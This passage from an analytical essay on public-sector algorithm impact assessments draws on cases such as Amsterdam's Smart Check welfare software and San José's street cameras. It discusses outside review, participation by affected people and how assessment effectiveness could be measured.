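Publishing an assessment helps most when outsiders also get the evidence behind it. Amsterdam gave Lighthouse Reports its code and documents, and ran the journalists' tests on applicants' data that it couldn't legally share. This access revealed the harm to parents. The arrangement took eight months, and the journalists had to trust the city, because it supplied the totals and couldn't fully reproduce some of its earlier results. By contrast, Rotterdam told the same journalists that it had never tested its own welfare software for bias against vulnerable groups.

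Publishing a description of a system achieves less on its own. Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, labels the system "out of use" but still lists the advantages the city expected before the pilot. It omits the fact that the pilot failed to deliver them.

In San José, publicity had more effect than the assessment. Residents who took part in the assessment of the city's street cameras feared that officials would use images of lived-in vehicles to punish people instead of finding them housing. The Guardian then raised many of the same concerns on its front page, and the city stopped searching for tents and lived-in vehicles. Data & Society, which ran the assessment, credits the newspaper with getting the city to act. The assessment did give the city the idea for its new focus, road safety, which residents had named as a priority. City staff later said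 that a public assessment could have dealt with some of the concerns before the article appeared.

**Outside review.** Amsterdam's data protection officer, the commission and Deloitte all supported a project that later failed on both fairness and accuracy, so counting approvals can be misleading. Reviewers can check from documents whether a plan is lawful and sensible, but only results from real applications could show that the software flagged too many people. The city would have learned more from a reviewer who had to approve the results of a small trial before the software could affect anyone's payment.

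**A say for affected people.** The Participation Council got the city to remove variables from the software, but it couldn't change the software's purpose because the city consulted it about two years after the design began. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Such a question is useful in the first month of a project, but almost useless by the third year.

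The pilot's manager thought that the council's members would never have accepted Smart Check, because they feared another scandal. They were right about the risk of bias, but a veto would also have protected the caseworkers' method, which one longtime member said the council had always considered discriminatory. Rather than give such a council a veto, a city would do better to involve affected people when it chooses the problem, let them help set the limits at which a trial must end, and require a written answer to every objection. None of these studies has tested that combination.

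A city also can't expect consultation or appeal rights to win everyone over. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports research in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI welfare decisions only slightly and did not change their basic opposition. The researchers still recommend involving vulnerable groups in the design. Appeals are worth having anyway because they correct mistakes whether or not people trust the software.

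Amsterdam's Smart Check ended because one official could end it and had to answer to the city council for the result. US agencies are legally required to stop using high-impact AI if they can't properly reduce its risks. These examples don't show how often officials use such powers. Officials may also stop a system to avoid embarrassment, as critics of the Amsterdam decision suspected, without asking whether the old method is worse. A decision to stop should therefore include a plan for the method that remains. In Amsterdam, that would have meant correcting the caseworkers' bias.

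### What nobody has measured

No study has compared the harm done by similar AI systems with and without an impact assessment. If 10% of systems caused serious harm in their first year and an assessment cut that to 5%, a study would need about 430 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would also have to leave half of the systems unassessed, which would be hard to defend for any that could seriously hurt people.

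It is also unknown whether a 200-hour assessment finds more than a 20-hour one, or which tasks are worth doing. A cheaper experiment could answer part of this. Researchers could take a system whose faults are already known and give its early documents to 40 teams that don't know the outcome. Half the teams would have 20 hours and half 100, and some in each half could also interview people like those affected. The researchers would count how many of the real faults each team found and how many false alarms it raised. Amsterdam's published material would suit this test because it includes the code, the bias results and the outcome of the pilot. The results would also replace an invented figure in the earlier calculation of how much assessment is enough, which assumed that each hour catches 1% of the remaining faults.
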